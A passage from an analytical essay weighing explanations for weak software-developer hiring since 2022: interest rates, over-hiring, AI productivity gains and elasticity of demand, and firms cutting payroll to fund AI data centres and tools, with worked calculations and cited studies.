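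A much milder slowdown would have the same effect over a longer period. If firms each year hired 20% fewer 22-year-olds than before the slowdown, the youngest group would be 5% smaller after one year and 20% smaller after four, which is about the size of the fall among young developers since late 2022.

Beginners also depend on other people changing jobs. In a strong market, firms hire experienced developers from one another, and each move leaves a vacancy that someone more junior can fill. Fewer people change jobs in a weak market, so fewer of these vacancies open. Iscenko and Curto Millet cite LinkedIn figures from July 2025 showing that entry-level hiring was 23% below its pre-pandemic level and overall hiring was 18% below. Entry-level hiring fell further, but most of its decline was shared across the job market.

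Interest rates may also matter here. A beginner takes up senior colleagues' time at first and makes up for it later, if they stay. Hiring one is therefore a small long-term investment, and higher rates make such investments less attractive compared with hiring someone who can already do the job.

Comparing junior and senior job postings is one way to separate the two explanations, because the ageing effect changes who has a job but not which jobs firms advertise. Iscenko and Curto Millet found that junior and senior postings in the most exposed occupations fell roughly in parallel after the spring of 2022, and that junior postings stabilised sooner. Liberty Street Economics also found no clear divergence between junior and senior postings. But Westby and colleagues, using postings data from the same company, found that junior software postings fell by 14% to 15% more than senior ones in the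 year after ChatGPT's release.

Some of the disagreement probably comes from which jobs the studies covered and how they measured seniority. Westby and colleagues looked only at software, while the other two studies pooled it with many other occupations. Westby and colleagues also classified postings by the years of experience required, while the other two used Lightcast's own labels, which it infers partly from job titles. If a firm kept the title "software engineer" but began asking for four years' experience instead of two, Westby and colleagues would no longer count the posting as junior, but Lightcast still might. For developers, the study by Westby and colleagues is the most relevant of the three.

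Remote work may also have hurt beginners' job prospects. SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, notes that it can slow learning on the job, which makes young workers less valuable to hire. But remote work explains little of the payroll gap. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues control for how much remote work each occupation offers, the shortfall among the most exposed young workers shrinks only from 17.9 to 15.2 percentage points.

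### Studies that find little or no effect of AI

Several studies have looked for damage from AI and found almost none. They measure different things, and some could not have detected a collapse in junior developer hiring even if AI had caused one.

The most detailed study, *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026), surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in Denmark in late 2024, across 11 occupations exposed to AI, including software development. It linked their answers to official records of pay, hours and jobs through December 2024, and compared people who used chatbots with similar people who didn't, before and after the tools arrived. Average effects on earnings and recorded hours were close to zero, and the estimates rule out average effects larger than 2%. There was no significant effect in any of the 11 occupations.

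The study also speaks to hiring, because it compares workplaces that encouraged chatbot use with those that didn't. Early-career employment in exposed occupations fell in Denmark, as it did in the United States, but workplaces that encouraged AI did not account for the decline. They didn't hire fewer young people than other workplaces either. This is awkward for the AI explanation. (It is also a reminder that the American tax rule can't be the whole story, since it doesn't apply to Danish employers.)

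But the comparison could miss an effect that reached both kinds of workplace. About 40% of workers whose employers did nothing to promote chatbots had still used one at work. A firm might also hire fewer beginners because it expects AI to improve, whatever its current policy. The records end two months before Anthropic released Claude Code, so they cover a period when most people used AI by asking a chatbot questions. Bonin and colleagues, also using Danish data, did find less hiring at firms that adopted AI.

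In Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now*, Martha Gimbel and colleagues at the Budget Lab at Yale report that the mix of occupations in the American workforce stayed broadly stable for 33 months after ChatGPT's release. If AI were replacing workers on a large scale, that mix should have changed unusually fast. An update on 14 October 2026 still found no link between AI use and employment or unemployment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

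This method would detect mass displacement, but losses among young developers are far too small for it to detect. Coders make up about 3.7% of American workers. If a tenth of them are aged 22 to 25 and a fifth of those jobs disappeared, the loss would be less than 0.1% of total employment. The study also relies on the government's monthly household survey, whose sample is too small to reveal much about narrow age groups within specific occupations.

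Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory of Anthropic used the same household survey for a study published in March 2026. They scored occupations by how much of the work people already use Claude for, giving more weight to tasks that Claude does without much human help. They compared unemployment among the quarter of workers in the highest-scoring occupations with that among the 30% whose work showed no measurable use of Claude. The gap between the two unemployment rates had barely changed since ChatGPT's release.

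They estimate that they could have detected a relative rise in unemployment of about one percentage point. That is precise enough to rule out a white-collar recession, but not a serious downturn among developers. Coders are only about 15% of the most exposed quarter, so if unemployment rose only among them, their rate would have to rise by nearly 7 points to raise the group's average by one.

Unemployment is also a poor measure of what happens to beginners. A graduate who has never worked has no previous occupation for the survey to record, and one who goes back to university doesn't count as unemployed. Massenkoff and McCrory also looked at how often people aged 22 to 25 started new jobs. The rate at which this group entered the most exposed occupations was 14% lower after ChatGPT's release than in 2022, with no such fall among older workers. The result is only just statistically significant,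 but it is consistent with the payroll records.

Other research on unemployment conflicts. Economic Innovation Group (2025), a Washington think tank, found unemployment rising faster among the workers least exposed to AI. In a Cleveland Fed paper, *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI*, Kaymak (2026) found that unemployment had risen more in exposed occupations, especially among the young. People in those occupations were taking longer to find new jobs, but weren't losing jobs faster. Kaymak's study covers a later period, so the market may have changed, but differences in how the two studies measure exposure could also help explain the conflicting results.

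### Whether interest rates can explain the gap among young workers

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) replied to the sceptics in February in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*. If higher rates caused the gap between young workers in jobs more and less exposed to AI, the most exposed jobs should be the most sensitive to interest rates. They took estimates of that sensitivity from research by Zens and colleagues and found a weak correlation in the opposite direction, with more exposed jobs tending to be less sensitive. Construction, for example, is very sensitive to rates and hardly exposed to AI. They also split occupations into two groups by sensitivity to rates, and young workers in the jobs most exposed to AI did worse than average in both.

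In their August 2026 revision, Brynjolfsson and colleagues added the same measure to their main comparison, and the shortfall among the most exposed young workers went from 17.9 to 17.8 percentage points. This suggests that interest rates explain little of the shortfall, but the measure may not suit software. Zens and colleagues estimated it from rate changes before 2020, which mainly affected industries that make goods, and it doesn't separate young workers from old ones. It also wouldn't capture a start-up that lost its venture funding in 2022. Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that it may fit office work poorly.

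Iscenko and Curto Millet have no better measure, so they rely on differences between industries. About 38% of the workers most exposed to AI, but under 2% of the least exposed, are in information, finance or professional services, which they consider especially sensitive to the cost of capital. They add that job postings for exposed occupations also fell further in early 2020, when generative AI could not have been responsible. But in the payroll records, hiring fell less in exposed occupations during the pandemic, so it is far from clear that these jobs suffer more in every downturn.

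The economists concede that causes other than AI probably explain at least part of the decline before 2024, and they attribute the losses among young software developers to several causes.

Their best argument against the claim that interest rates caused the gap is that it kept growing after rates fell. The Federal Reserve stopped raising rates in July 2023 and began cutting them in September 2024, yet the gap was still widening in June 2026. If high rates had been the cause, the gap should have started to narrow by then.

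This is less conclusive than it sounds, because the gap can keep widening as workers age, even without fresh cuts in hiring. Suppose that in November 2022 firms cut their hiring of 22-year-olds into exposed jobs, relative to other jobs, and then held it at the lower level. The gap would keep widening for four years, until the last people hired at the old rate had turned 26. It would reach two-thirds of its final size by July 2025 and 90% by June 2026, so a gap of 15% at the first date would grow to about 20% at the second, very close to the actual 19%. Some people enter these jobs at 23 or later, so the real gap should have levelled off somewhat sooner.

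The interest-rate explanation does not explain well why hiring stayed low in jobs exposed to AI in particular after rates came down, or why young people lost the most ground in occupations where users hand whole tasks to Claude. The AI explanation explains little about 2022 and early 2023, when postings for senior developers also collapsed and few firms had tools that could replace anyone. Most plausibly, rates and over-hiring caused most of the fall in hiring up to the end of 2023, and AI has since helped to keep entry-level hiring from recovering. If AI is not cutting hiring any further, the gap among young workers should stop widening by about the end of 2026.

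## The view that cheaper software creates more developer jobs

American firms appear to employ more software developers now than when ChatGPT came out, although they hire fewer people and employ far fewer young developers. Economists who are hopeful about the occupation don't find this surprising, because they expect cheaper software to raise demand so much that firms need more developers, even though each program takes less work.

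Bessen (2026), in *Why AI hasn’t killed software developer jobs*, counts 2.5 million software developers in the United States in February 2026, over 400,000 more than when ChatGPT appeared. Bessen, an economist at Boston University, also calculates that the country's inflation-adjusted software output per developer grew by 3.9% a year from 2003 to 2022 and by 6.0% a year from 2022 to 2025. Total output has grown faster, at about 9.3% a year, so firms have needed more developers despite the gain in productivity.

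### How many developers there are

The 2.5 million figure is for a single month and looks high. In 2025, the developer workforce averaged 2.33 million people, of whom 76,000 were unemployed and about 2.25 million were employed, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Unemployment levels and rates by detailed occupation, 2025 Annual Averages*. Employment is unlikely to have risen 11% above that average by February, so much of the difference is probably sampling noise.

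Bessen's figures imply that there were at most 2.1 million developers in November 2022. The average for 2025 is about 150,000 higher, a gain of 7%, rather than 400,000 higher. The smaller gain also fits Bessen's growth rates better. If output grows 9.3% a year and output per developer grows 6.0%, the number of developers grows only about 3% a year.

Other sources give different totals. Data USA's *Software developers* puts the workforce at 2.02 million in 2024, while a Bureau of Labor Statistics survey of employers found 1.53 million in May 2022. Taking the start and end figures from different sources can therefore produce very different growth rates.

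Some of the growth may also come from workers changing job titles. The number of full-time "computer programmers" fell from 422,000 in 2022 to 352,000 in 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employed full time* (2026). If all 70,000 had become "software developers", they would account for nearly half of the 150,000 increase.

Crane and Soto found that coder employment has been roughly flat since late 2022 in industries where more than a tenth of workers are coders. It kept growing in the rest of the economy, where developers mostly build software for their own employer. Employment at software publishers rose 27% between 2020 and 2022 but only 1% over the next two years, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment for Information* (2025). The bureau's *All Employees, Computer Systems Design and Related Services* (2026) shows that computer systems design, the contracting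 industry that employs about a third of coders, lost about 18,000 jobs of all kinds between August and December 2025.

Lemire (2026), in *The data does not show mass unemployment*, points out that developers made up a larger share of the American population in 2025 than in 2021. This is good evidence against mass job losses, but the comparison also includes the last year of the hiring boom. Developer employment has probably risen since ChatGPT's release, but by much less than 400,000.

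### When higher productivity creates jobs

Whether higher productivity creates jobs depends on how much more customers buy when prices fall. Economists measure this with the elasticity of demand, the percentage rise in the quantity bought when the price falls by one percent.

Let A be the amount of software a developer produces compared with before, so that A = 1.5 means 50% more. Suppose that wages stay the same, that developers are the only cost of making software, and that competition forces firms to pass all their savings on to customers. The price then changes in proportion to 1/A. If the elasticity of demand is e, the quantity of software that customers buy changes in proportion to A^e. Each developer produces A times as much, so the number of developers changes in proportion to A^e divided by A, which is

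A^(e − 1).

If productivity rises by half (A = 1.5), the price falls by a third. With an elasticity e of 0.5, customers buy only 22% more software, and employment falls by 18%. If e is 1, they buy 50% more, which offsets the higher productivity, so employment doesn't change. If e is 1.5, they buy 84% more, and employment rises by 22%. Developers therefore gain from higher productivity only if e is above 1.

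But developers are not the only cost. Firms also pay for computing, offices, sales and, increasingly, the AI tools themselves. (On figures from Fortune, the heaviest AI user at Meta could have cost the company more than $1.4 million in 30 days.) If labour is 60% of the cost of software, a 1% rise in productivity lowers the price by only about 0.6%, and employment changes in proportion to

A^(0.6e − 1).

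An elasticity of 1.5 is no longer enough for employment to grow. With A = 1.5, employment falls by about 4%. The elasticity would have to be above 1.67, or 1 divided by 0.6. Both figures are slightly too low, because labour's share of the cost shrinks as developers become more productive. If the other costs of each program stay the same, employment falls by about 7%.

Firms may also keep some of the savings instead of lowering prices. In the extreme case, a software company with no serious competitors keeps its price the same, sells as much as before and needs a third fewer developers. This matters less for a bank or hospital that writes its own software, because it gets the whole saving at once and some projects that used to cost too much become worth doing.

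### How much AI raises developers' output

Bessen cites case studies in which AI raised output per developer by 30%, 50% or more. In field studies from 2025 and 2026, the gains range from almost nothing to a near tripling, depending mostly on what the researchers counted.

The earliest AI tools completed a line of code as the developer typed. *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026) reports that Cui and colleagues found these tools raised the number of completed tasks by 26% in three field experiments with 4,867 developers. Coding agents, such as Claude Code, came later and can write and edit code across a whole project.

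Trials of the newer tools have become hard to run. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems, asked experienced open-source developers to list tasks they planned to do, then randomly chose which tasks they could use AI on. In the first trial, in early 2025, tasks took 19% longer with AI. In a second trial that began in August 2025, tasks took 18% less time with AI among ten developers from the first trial, and 4% less among 47 new recruits. Neither of these reductions is statistically distinguishable from zero.

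METR considers both new estimates a likely lower bound on the gain and very weak evidence of its size. Many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI, even for $50 an hour, so the keenest AI users stayed out of the trial. Between 30% and 50% of those who took part said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI.

Microsoft has data on a much larger group. In *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026) studied engineers there who began using Claude Code or a similar tool, GitHub's Copilot CLI, in the second week of January 2026. They estimated how many merged pull requests (sets of code changes accepted into a project) these engineers would have had without the tools, based on engineers who never tried either one. The actual number through the end of April was 24% higher,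 with a plausible range of 14.5% to 33.7%.

The gain did not clearly fade over the four months. When Murphy-Hill and colleagues tested a false rollout date of October 2025, they found no effect, which supports their result. But engineers chose whether to adopt, and some may have done so when a busy project began. Counting pull requests also overstates the output of people who split their work into small pieces. The three researchers work for Microsoft, which sells AI coding tools. On the other hand, Microsoft's engineers already had older AI tools, so the 24% gain is in addition to any gain from those.

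*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) found that AI tools increased the amount of code developers wrote much more than the amount of software they released. The study followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and matched each adopter of an AI tool with a similar developer who had been active in the same week a year earlier. Using all three generations of tools, from line completion to agents that work unattended, raised the number of commits (saved sets of changes) by 180%, the number of projects people worked on by 50%, and the number of releases (versions packaged for users) by 30%.

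People tend to adopt a tool when they are about to work harder, which could inflate all these figures. Demirer and colleagues checked for this by applying the same method to two products without AI. One had no lasting effect on commits. Commits rose by 23% after developers adopted the other, far less than the 109% for agents that work alongside a developer. The estimate for releases is less certain, because releases rose by 29% among users of Claude Code but by about 1% or less among users of two rival agents, and Claude Code may have attracted more skilled developers.

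Quality problems may also offset part of the gain. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI programming, reports data that the company Faros AI collected on 22,000 developers up to May 2026. Individual developers were still producing more, but code review time, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request had all grown several times faster than output.

The table applies the formula to some of these estimates. The last column assumes that labour is 60% of the cost of software.

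| Estimate of output per developer | A | Change in jobs if e = 0.5 | Change in jobs if e = 1.5 | If e = 1.5 and labour is 60% of cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR, new recruits | 1.04 | −2% | +2% | 0% |
| Murphy-Hill and colleagues, merged pull requests | 1.24 | −10% | +11% | −2% |
| Demirer and colleagues, releases | 1.3 | −12% | +14% | −3% |
| Bessen, larger case-study gain | 1.5 | −18% | +22% | −4% |
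| Demirer and colleagues, commits | 2.8 | −40% | +67% | −10% |

As long as AI makes developers more productive, whether jobs are gained or lost depends on the elasticity and on labour's share of the cost. The size of the productivity gain affects only how many. An A of 1.2 to 1.3 is probably the most sensible estimate for the tools of early 2026, because customers pay for working software, not commits. On that estimate, total employment would rise or fall only modestly.

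### Whether lower prices caused the growth

In Bessen's figures, output grew 9.3% a year and productivity grew 6.0%. Dividing the first by the second gives an elasticity of about 1.55, but this treats all the growth in output as a response to lower prices. Companies would have bought more software anyway as the economy grew and more business moved online. If demand would have grown by 3.3% a year without any fall in price, the elasticity is only 1, and if it would have grown by 5%, the elasticity is about 0.7.

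Bessen calculates productivity by dividing output by the number of developers, so output grows faster than productivity whenever the number of developers rises, whatever the reason. The faster growth in output is therefore not separate evidence of elastic demand.

A better test is whether software output grew faster when productivity did. By Crane and Soto's estimates, productivity growth rose by about 2 percentage points a year after 2022, while growth in coder employment slowed by at least 3 points. If developer employment slowed by as much, growth in software output must have slowed by at least a point. Cheaper software should have increased it. High interest rates could have hidden that effect by reducing demand at the same time, so the slowdown doesn't prove that demand is inelastic. But the figures offer little support for the claim that AI has already created developer jobs by making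 software cheaper.

Bessen would object to the narrow focus on price, because technology also improves products and makes new ones possible, and people buy those for reasons other than cost. If AI leads to a medical records system that no one could have built before, the extra demand is an effect of AI even if no price has fallen. The simple formula could therefore understate job growth. But including this demand makes the argument harder to test, because any growth in demand could then count as an effect of better technology.

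The productivity figures are uncertain. To measure real output, statisticians have to separate changes in price from changes in quality, which is difficult because software changes with every update. The speed-up since 2022 adds up to only about 6% over three years, so a modest error in the price index or the number of developers could account for all of it. Bessen calls the recent data only suggestive.

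### The history of textiles and the limits of demand

Demand can also stop responding to price. In the nineteenth century, machines eliminated most of the labour needed to make a yard of cloth. Cloth became far cheaper, and people who had owned few clothes bought many more, so the number of textile workers grew for over a century. By the mid-twentieth century, people had plenty of clothes and manufacturers already used cloth in many other products. Further price cuts no longer raised sales by much, and employment fell. Bessen notes that steel and car making went through a similar rise and decline.

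In the formula, e was above 1 for a long time and then fell below it, so productivity growth that had created jobs began to destroy them. A mill worker could not have predicted when this would happen from the first hundred years of employment figures, which is a reason for caution about software's record too.

Bessen accepts that this could happen to software but sees no sign of it yet. Output per developer rose by 150% between 2003 and 2025, thanks to better tools, cloud computing and free shared code, and total output rose even more. Bessen sees little reason why another 50% increase would have a different result.

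One reason is that AI might deliver a 50% gain in three or four years, while the same gain would take more than ten at the 2003 to 2022 rate. Businesses need time to think of new uses for cheap software and to reorganise around them, so Crane and Soto consider an elastic response more likely in the long run than in the short run. Employment could dip for several years even if it later grew well past its old level.

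In *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*, Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) think demand for software is far from any limit. They contrast software with food. People can eat only so much, so mechanisation drastically reduced the number of farm jobs. But the amount of software in the world has grown about a millionfold, and a modern car runs on about a hundred million lines of code. People now also use AI to make small, single-purpose programs that nobody would have paid a developer to write.

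The evidence from app stores is less encouraging. Demirer and colleagues tracked four large marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's, and found more new apps since mid-2025, with a sharp acceleration at two of them. But total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the four, and a growing share of new apps had almost no users. The new apps may be poor, or people may need longer to discover them. Consumers also have limited time and attention, however cheap apps become. The findings apply mainly to consumer apps, because the study doesn't cover software that companies buy or build for their own use, which is the main hope for more developer jobs.

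### Software made with little human labour

If AI could produce software almost unaided, customers might buy ten times as much without firms needing any more developers. In the formula, the smaller labour's share of the cost, the more elastic demand must be for employment to grow. The elasticity has to be above 1.67 if labour is 60% of the cost, above 3.3 if it is 30%, and above 10 if it is 10%. Few products have demand anywhere near that elastic.

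Bessen replies that, for the near future, people still have to design new products and check that the software does what they intended. Narayanan and Kapoor generalize this argument by dividing software work into deciding what to build, building it, and taking responsibility for the result. AI has greatly reduced the work of building, but they think the other two parts are hard to automate for reasons that better models won't remove. Someone has to weigh what users need against what the business can afford, and someone has to be accountable if a payment system fails.

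Their argument implies a limit to the gains from faster coding. Studies they cite found that developers spend between 9% and 61% of their time on coding. If AI cut that time to zero and nothing else changed, output per developer would rise to between about 1.1 and 2.6 times its old level. Demirer and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from their data. They estimate that human effort and AI-written code are very poor substitutes for each other, so most of the extra code has to wait for people to review and release it.

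But this describes how teams worked with the tools available up to early 2026, and the limit may change. Claude Code's effect on commits rose sharply among early users after the release of Opus 4.5, a stronger model. Agents that work unattended raised the number of pull requests by 72%, twice their effect on commits, which suggests that they are taking over more than writing code. The payments company Stripe merges over 1,300 pull requests a week in which agents wrote all the code, according to *Vibe Coding*.

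Narayanan and Kapoor answer that society can choose to keep people accountable through law and professional norms, however capable AI becomes. This argument is persuasive for banks, hospitals and aircraft makers, where a failure can lead to a lawsuit or more serious harm. It is much less persuasive for an internal sales report or a simple website, where a firm may accept occasional mistakes to avoid paying a developer. This simpler work has also been a common way into the profession.

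Even if people remain essential, they may not be software engineers. A lawyer with a good agent might build legal software without hiring anyone. Narayanan and Kapoor expect otherwise, because enthusiasts made similar promises about the programming languages FORTRAN, COBOL and SQL, and the hard part turned out to be judgement rather than syntax. But a lawyer had to learn SQL to use it, whereas an agent takes instructions in English. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that the new work will need a mix of software skills, AI skills and knowledge of the field, and that today's engineers may not adapt to it best.

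## The view that companies cut payroll to pay for AI computing

Software engineers could lose their jobs because of AI even if it did none of their work and customers kept buying more software. A company that spends far more on chips and data centres has to get the money from somewhere, and payroll is one of the largest costs that managers can cut quickly. Quartz's *AI isn't replacing workers* makes this argument, drawing on Daniel Keum of Columbia Business School, who says companies are moving resources to AI and away from everything else. On this view, a laid-off engineer's work may still need doing, but the company would rather spend the money on computing.

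### How much the largest companies are spending

Capital expenditure is spending on assets that last for years, such as buildings and servers. Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent company), Meta and Microsoft together spent more than $210 billion on it in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). The table shows how much each company told investors it expected to spend in 2026, except for Microsoft's January figure, which is Fitzgerald's estimate.

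| Company | Expected in January 2026 | Expected in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Alphabet | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Meta | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Microsoft | at least $140 billion | $170 billion |

The October figures total $720 billion to $740 billion. Not all of this is for AI, and Microsoft's financial year ends in June, so its figure may cover different months from the others. Oracle, which rents out computing power to AI companies, spends much less. Quartz reported that early in 2026, analysts at Futurum Group put the total for all five companies at $660 billion to $690 billion. The January figures for the other four total at least $630 billion, so Oracle's share was probably in the tens of billions.

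The four largest spenders spent only about $250 billion in all of 2024. Most of the increase therefore came after software job postings collapsed in 2022 and 2023, so AI spending can't have caused that collapse. It could help explain why hiring has stayed low since.

### What managers have said

In April 2026 Meta told its staff that it would lay off about 8,000 people, a tenth of its workforce, and leave unfilled another 6,000 jobs it had planned to fill. Janelle Gale, Meta's head of human resources, wrote in a memo that the cuts would help "offset the other investments we're making". A Meta spokesperson confirmed the memo, according to OPB's *Meta will lay off 10% of its staff* (2026). The layoffs affected engineering and product teams most, according to IBTimes UK's *Meta First Asked Employees to Work From Home*.

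Atlassian, an Australian maker of workplace software, cut about 1,600 jobs, a tenth of its workforce, in March 2026. Its chief executive, Mike Cannon-Brookes, told staff in a message published by Atlassian (2026) that the cuts were "to self-fund further investment in AI and enterprise sales". More than 900 of the jobs were in software research and development, according to Tech Newsday's *Atlassian cuts 10% of workforce as company restructures around AI* (2026).

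But the same message also supports the replacement explanation. Cannon-Brookes wrote that it would be "disingenuous" to deny that AI affects which skills Atlassian needs and how many people it needs in some areas, UC Today reported. Before the cuts, he had predicted that Atlassian would employ more engineers in five years, according to The Next Web's *Atlassian is cutting 1,600 jobs and replacing its CTO*.

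The clearest statements about moving money come from Cisco, which makes networking equipment. When Cisco laid off 7% of its workforce in 2024, its chief executive, Chuck Robbins, said the company was "shifting hundreds of millions of dollars" into AI and other growing businesses. Scott Herren, then the finance chief, told investors to "think of it as reallocating versus being in pursuit of cost savings". Cisco announced another 4,000 job cuts in May 2026, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), but both remarks were about the 2024 layoffs.

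Managers know why they cut jobs, so their statements deserve some weight. But they have an incentive to present layoffs as an investment in the future, which sounds better than admitting that they hired too many people or that sales are weak. The savings from layoffs also don't all go to computing. Atlassian wanted to spend some of them on sales staff, and Cisco wanted to spend some on businesses other than AI.

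### Cash for data centres

A company must pay for a data centre during construction, often years before customers pay to use it. By Fitzgerald's count, free cash flow (the cash a business generates after paying for capital expenditure) at the four largest spenders fell from $209 billion to $62 billion in a year. In the third quarter of 2026 it was negative at Amazon, Alphabet and Meta.

Meta's accounts for the first half of 2026 show that it had much larger sources of money than layoffs (Meta, 2026). It bought back none of its own shares, after spending $22.9 billion on them in the first half of 2025. It also borrowed $24.9 billion in long-term debt, and it still had $90.3 billion in cash and securities at the end of June. Assuming the 8,000 people it laid off cost $300,000 each a year, the layoffs save $2.4 billion a year, about a tenth of what Meta saved in six months by not buying shares.

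The logic is also a problem, because a company that can borrow cheaply should keep every engineer who brings in more than they cost, however much it spends on chips. A need for cash would explain layoffs only if lenders were reluctant or managers disliked debt enough to give up profitable work. That might be true of a smaller company, but Meta borrowed in a single quarter ten times what its layoffs save in a year.

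### Later charges against profit

Protecting profit is a more plausible reason for cutting payroll. Salaries mostly reduce profit in the year a company pays them, but the company spreads the cost of a server over the years it expects to use it, as a yearly charge called depreciation. Alphabet depreciates its servers and networking equipment over about six years, and its data centres over seven to 40. A company can therefore double its capital expenditure with little immediate effect on profit, and then face rising charges for years.

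Suppose a company lays off 10,000 engineers who each cost it $300,000 a year. It saves $3 billion a year, about 2% of a $130 billion capital budget. But if the company writes that budget off evenly over 5.5 years, the saving offsets nearly 13% of the yearly charge of $23.6 billion.

The second percentage overstates how much the layoffs help because it counts only one year's purchases. If the company spends $130 billion every year, each year's purchases add a new charge to the existing ones. After five and a half years, the charges total $130 billion a year, and the $3 billion saving is again about 2% of that.

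Severance also uses up much of the first year's saving. Meta recorded $1.18 billion in severance for its May layoffs, or nearly $150,000 a person. Atlassian expected its cuts to cost about the same per person, $225 million to $236 million in total, according to CRN's *Atlassian Plans 1,600 Layoffs With Savings Shift To AI, Enterprise Sales*. At that rate, laying off 10,000 engineers would cost about $1.5 billion, half the company's annual saving. The example also ignores tax, the electricity the new servers use and any income the engineers would have brought in.

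The yearly charge may instead be lower than $23.6 billion, because buildings last longer than servers. About 65% of Alphabet's recent spending on technical infrastructure went on servers and networking equipment. With that mix, and assuming the equipment lasts 5.5 years and the buildings 20, the yearly charge would be $17.6 billion and the saving would offset 17% of it.

Meta's accounts suggest that layoffs can save enough to matter at this scale. Its depreciation in the second quarter of 2026 was $2.0 billion higher than a year earlier. If the 8,000 jobs cost $300,000 each a year, cutting them saves $600 million a quarter, or about 30% of that increase.

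But depreciation accounted for only about 13% of the $15 billion rise in Meta's total costs. Share-based pay rose by $2.8 billion, more than depreciation did, although headcount fell by 1%. Some of that increase may be linked to the layoffs, but Meta was also spending heavily to recruit AI specialists. Two days before the layoffs, it reassigned 7,000 employees to AI work, according to Bloomberg's *Meta Moves 7,000 Workers Into AI Roles Ahead of Job Cuts* (2026). Meta seems to have shifted spending from some employees to others, as well as from employees to machines.

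The squeeze got worse in the third quarter, when Meta's costs were 68% higher than a year earlier and its operating margin, the share of revenue left after operating costs, had fallen from 40% to 20% (Meta, 2026). AI wasn't the only cause, because Meta also faced billions of dollars in legal settlements (Gerut, 2026, *Meta's revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion*).

### AI bills in ordinary software budgets

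Most developers work for companies that rent AI rather than build data centres. These companies pay for each user's licence or for each token, a small piece of text, often part of a word, that a model reads or writes. The money often comes out of the same budget as developers' pay and other software.

Myers West reports in *Prepared Testimony and Statement for the Record*, written for a US Senate committee, that Uber used up its 2026 AI budget in four months. Uber's chief operating officer said the spending was becoming harder to justify because it wasn't producing useful features for customers. Myers West co-directs the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry.

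Suppose a company has $30 million a year for software development and employs 100 developers at $300,000 each. If AI tools cost $2,000 a month per developer, each developer costs $324,000 a year and the same budget pays for about 93. If the tools raise output per developer by 8%, those 93 produce as much as the 100 did. If the tools raise it by less, total output falls, and the company has cut the jobs only to pay for the tools.

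The 24% gain in accepted code changes among Microsoft engineers is well above 8%, so a company with similar results would not need to reduce its output. But a heavy user's bill can far exceed $2,000 a month, and a manager may have to cut staff before knowing whether the tools will pay for themselves.

The contractors that employ close to a third of American coders could suffer even if they buy no AI, because a client that spends more on tokens may postpone a contract. Goldman Sachs economists Jessica Rindels and David Mericle expect some displacement of this kind, according to Axios' *Quantifying the AI boom crowding-out effect*. They say it has little effect on total output because it mostly shifts spending from one part of the economy to another. Developers could still be hurt if their employers lose that spending.

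Some companies may cut pay instead of jobs. In a March 2026 survey of 866 American business leaders by ResumeBuilder.com, a website for job seekers, 54% said their companies had cut employees' compensation to free up money for AI or planned to, Quartz reported. The survey covered employees of all kinds, so it is weak evidence about developers in particular.

### Dearer borrowing for other companies

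The largest technology companies now borrow so much that they could make loans more expensive for other borrowers. Myers West warned the Senate committee that AI could draw capital away from other productive industries, and cited a Morgan Stanley forecast that AI companies would issue more than $500 billion of debt worldwide in 2026. A manufacturer that pays more to borrow might cancel a software project and the jobs attached to it.

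So far the effect is small. According to Axios, Rindels and Mericle estimate that the AI boom has raised corporate borrowing costs by 0.05 percentage points and perhaps reduced other investment by $10 billion. They put AI investment at about $600 billion for the year. A company that borrows $100 million would pay $50,000 more a year, a sixth of the cost of one engineer in the earlier example. The Federal Reserve raised its main interest rate by about 5 percentage points in 2022 and 2023, a hundred times as much. Higher borrowing costs from AI may have stopped a few software projects, but they can't explain much of the slump.

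### Investors who reward smaller workforces

A company may also lay people off because its managers think investors will approve. Investors can expect layoffs to raise profits soon, while a data centre may take years to earn back its cost, so a company can use layoffs to reassure investors about its spending on data centres. Managers who own shares gain if this works.

Atlassian's shares rose nearly 2% in after-hours trading when it announced its job cuts, according to *More Tech Layoffs* (Ekpotu, 2026). But The Next Web reported that they had lost more than half their value since January because investors feared that AI agents would make software like Atlassian's obsolete. A 2% rise on one evening is weak evidence that investors reward layoffs. The earlier fall may matter more, because a company whose share price has halved must grant twice as many shares to pay its staff the same amount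 in stock. That makes a smaller workforce attractive even if no AI tool has improved.

More than half of the information technology companies in the Russell 3000, a broad index of American shares, mentioned AI and labour together when they discussed their third-quarter results, according to *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026). This suggests that managers think investors want to hear about the subject, but it doesn't show how many jobs the companies cut because of AI.

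### Layoffs that companies attribute to AI

Lichtenberg also reports the most widely quoted count of AI layoffs, by Sarah Dong and Joseph Briggs of Goldman Sachs. They found that companies attributed 208,000 layoffs to AI from May 2023 through October 2026, or about 5,000 a month across all occupations. American employers lay off or discharge nearly two million people in a typical month.

The monthly counts of job cuts blamed on AI vary widely. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find jobs, counted a record 38,579 announced cuts in May 2026 and only 1,265 in October. This 97% drop does not mean that AI tools became that much less useful. A few large announcements can dominate a month, and companies may have changed how they explain their cuts. For 2026 as a whole, employers now cite market and economic conditions more often than AI.

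The label can exaggerate AI's role because a company may blame AI for layoffs it would have made anyway. It also doesn't separate jobs that AI replaced from jobs that a company cut to pay for AI. Andy Challenger, an executive at the outplacement firm, said in April that the money for those roles was going to AI whether or not AI was taking over the work.

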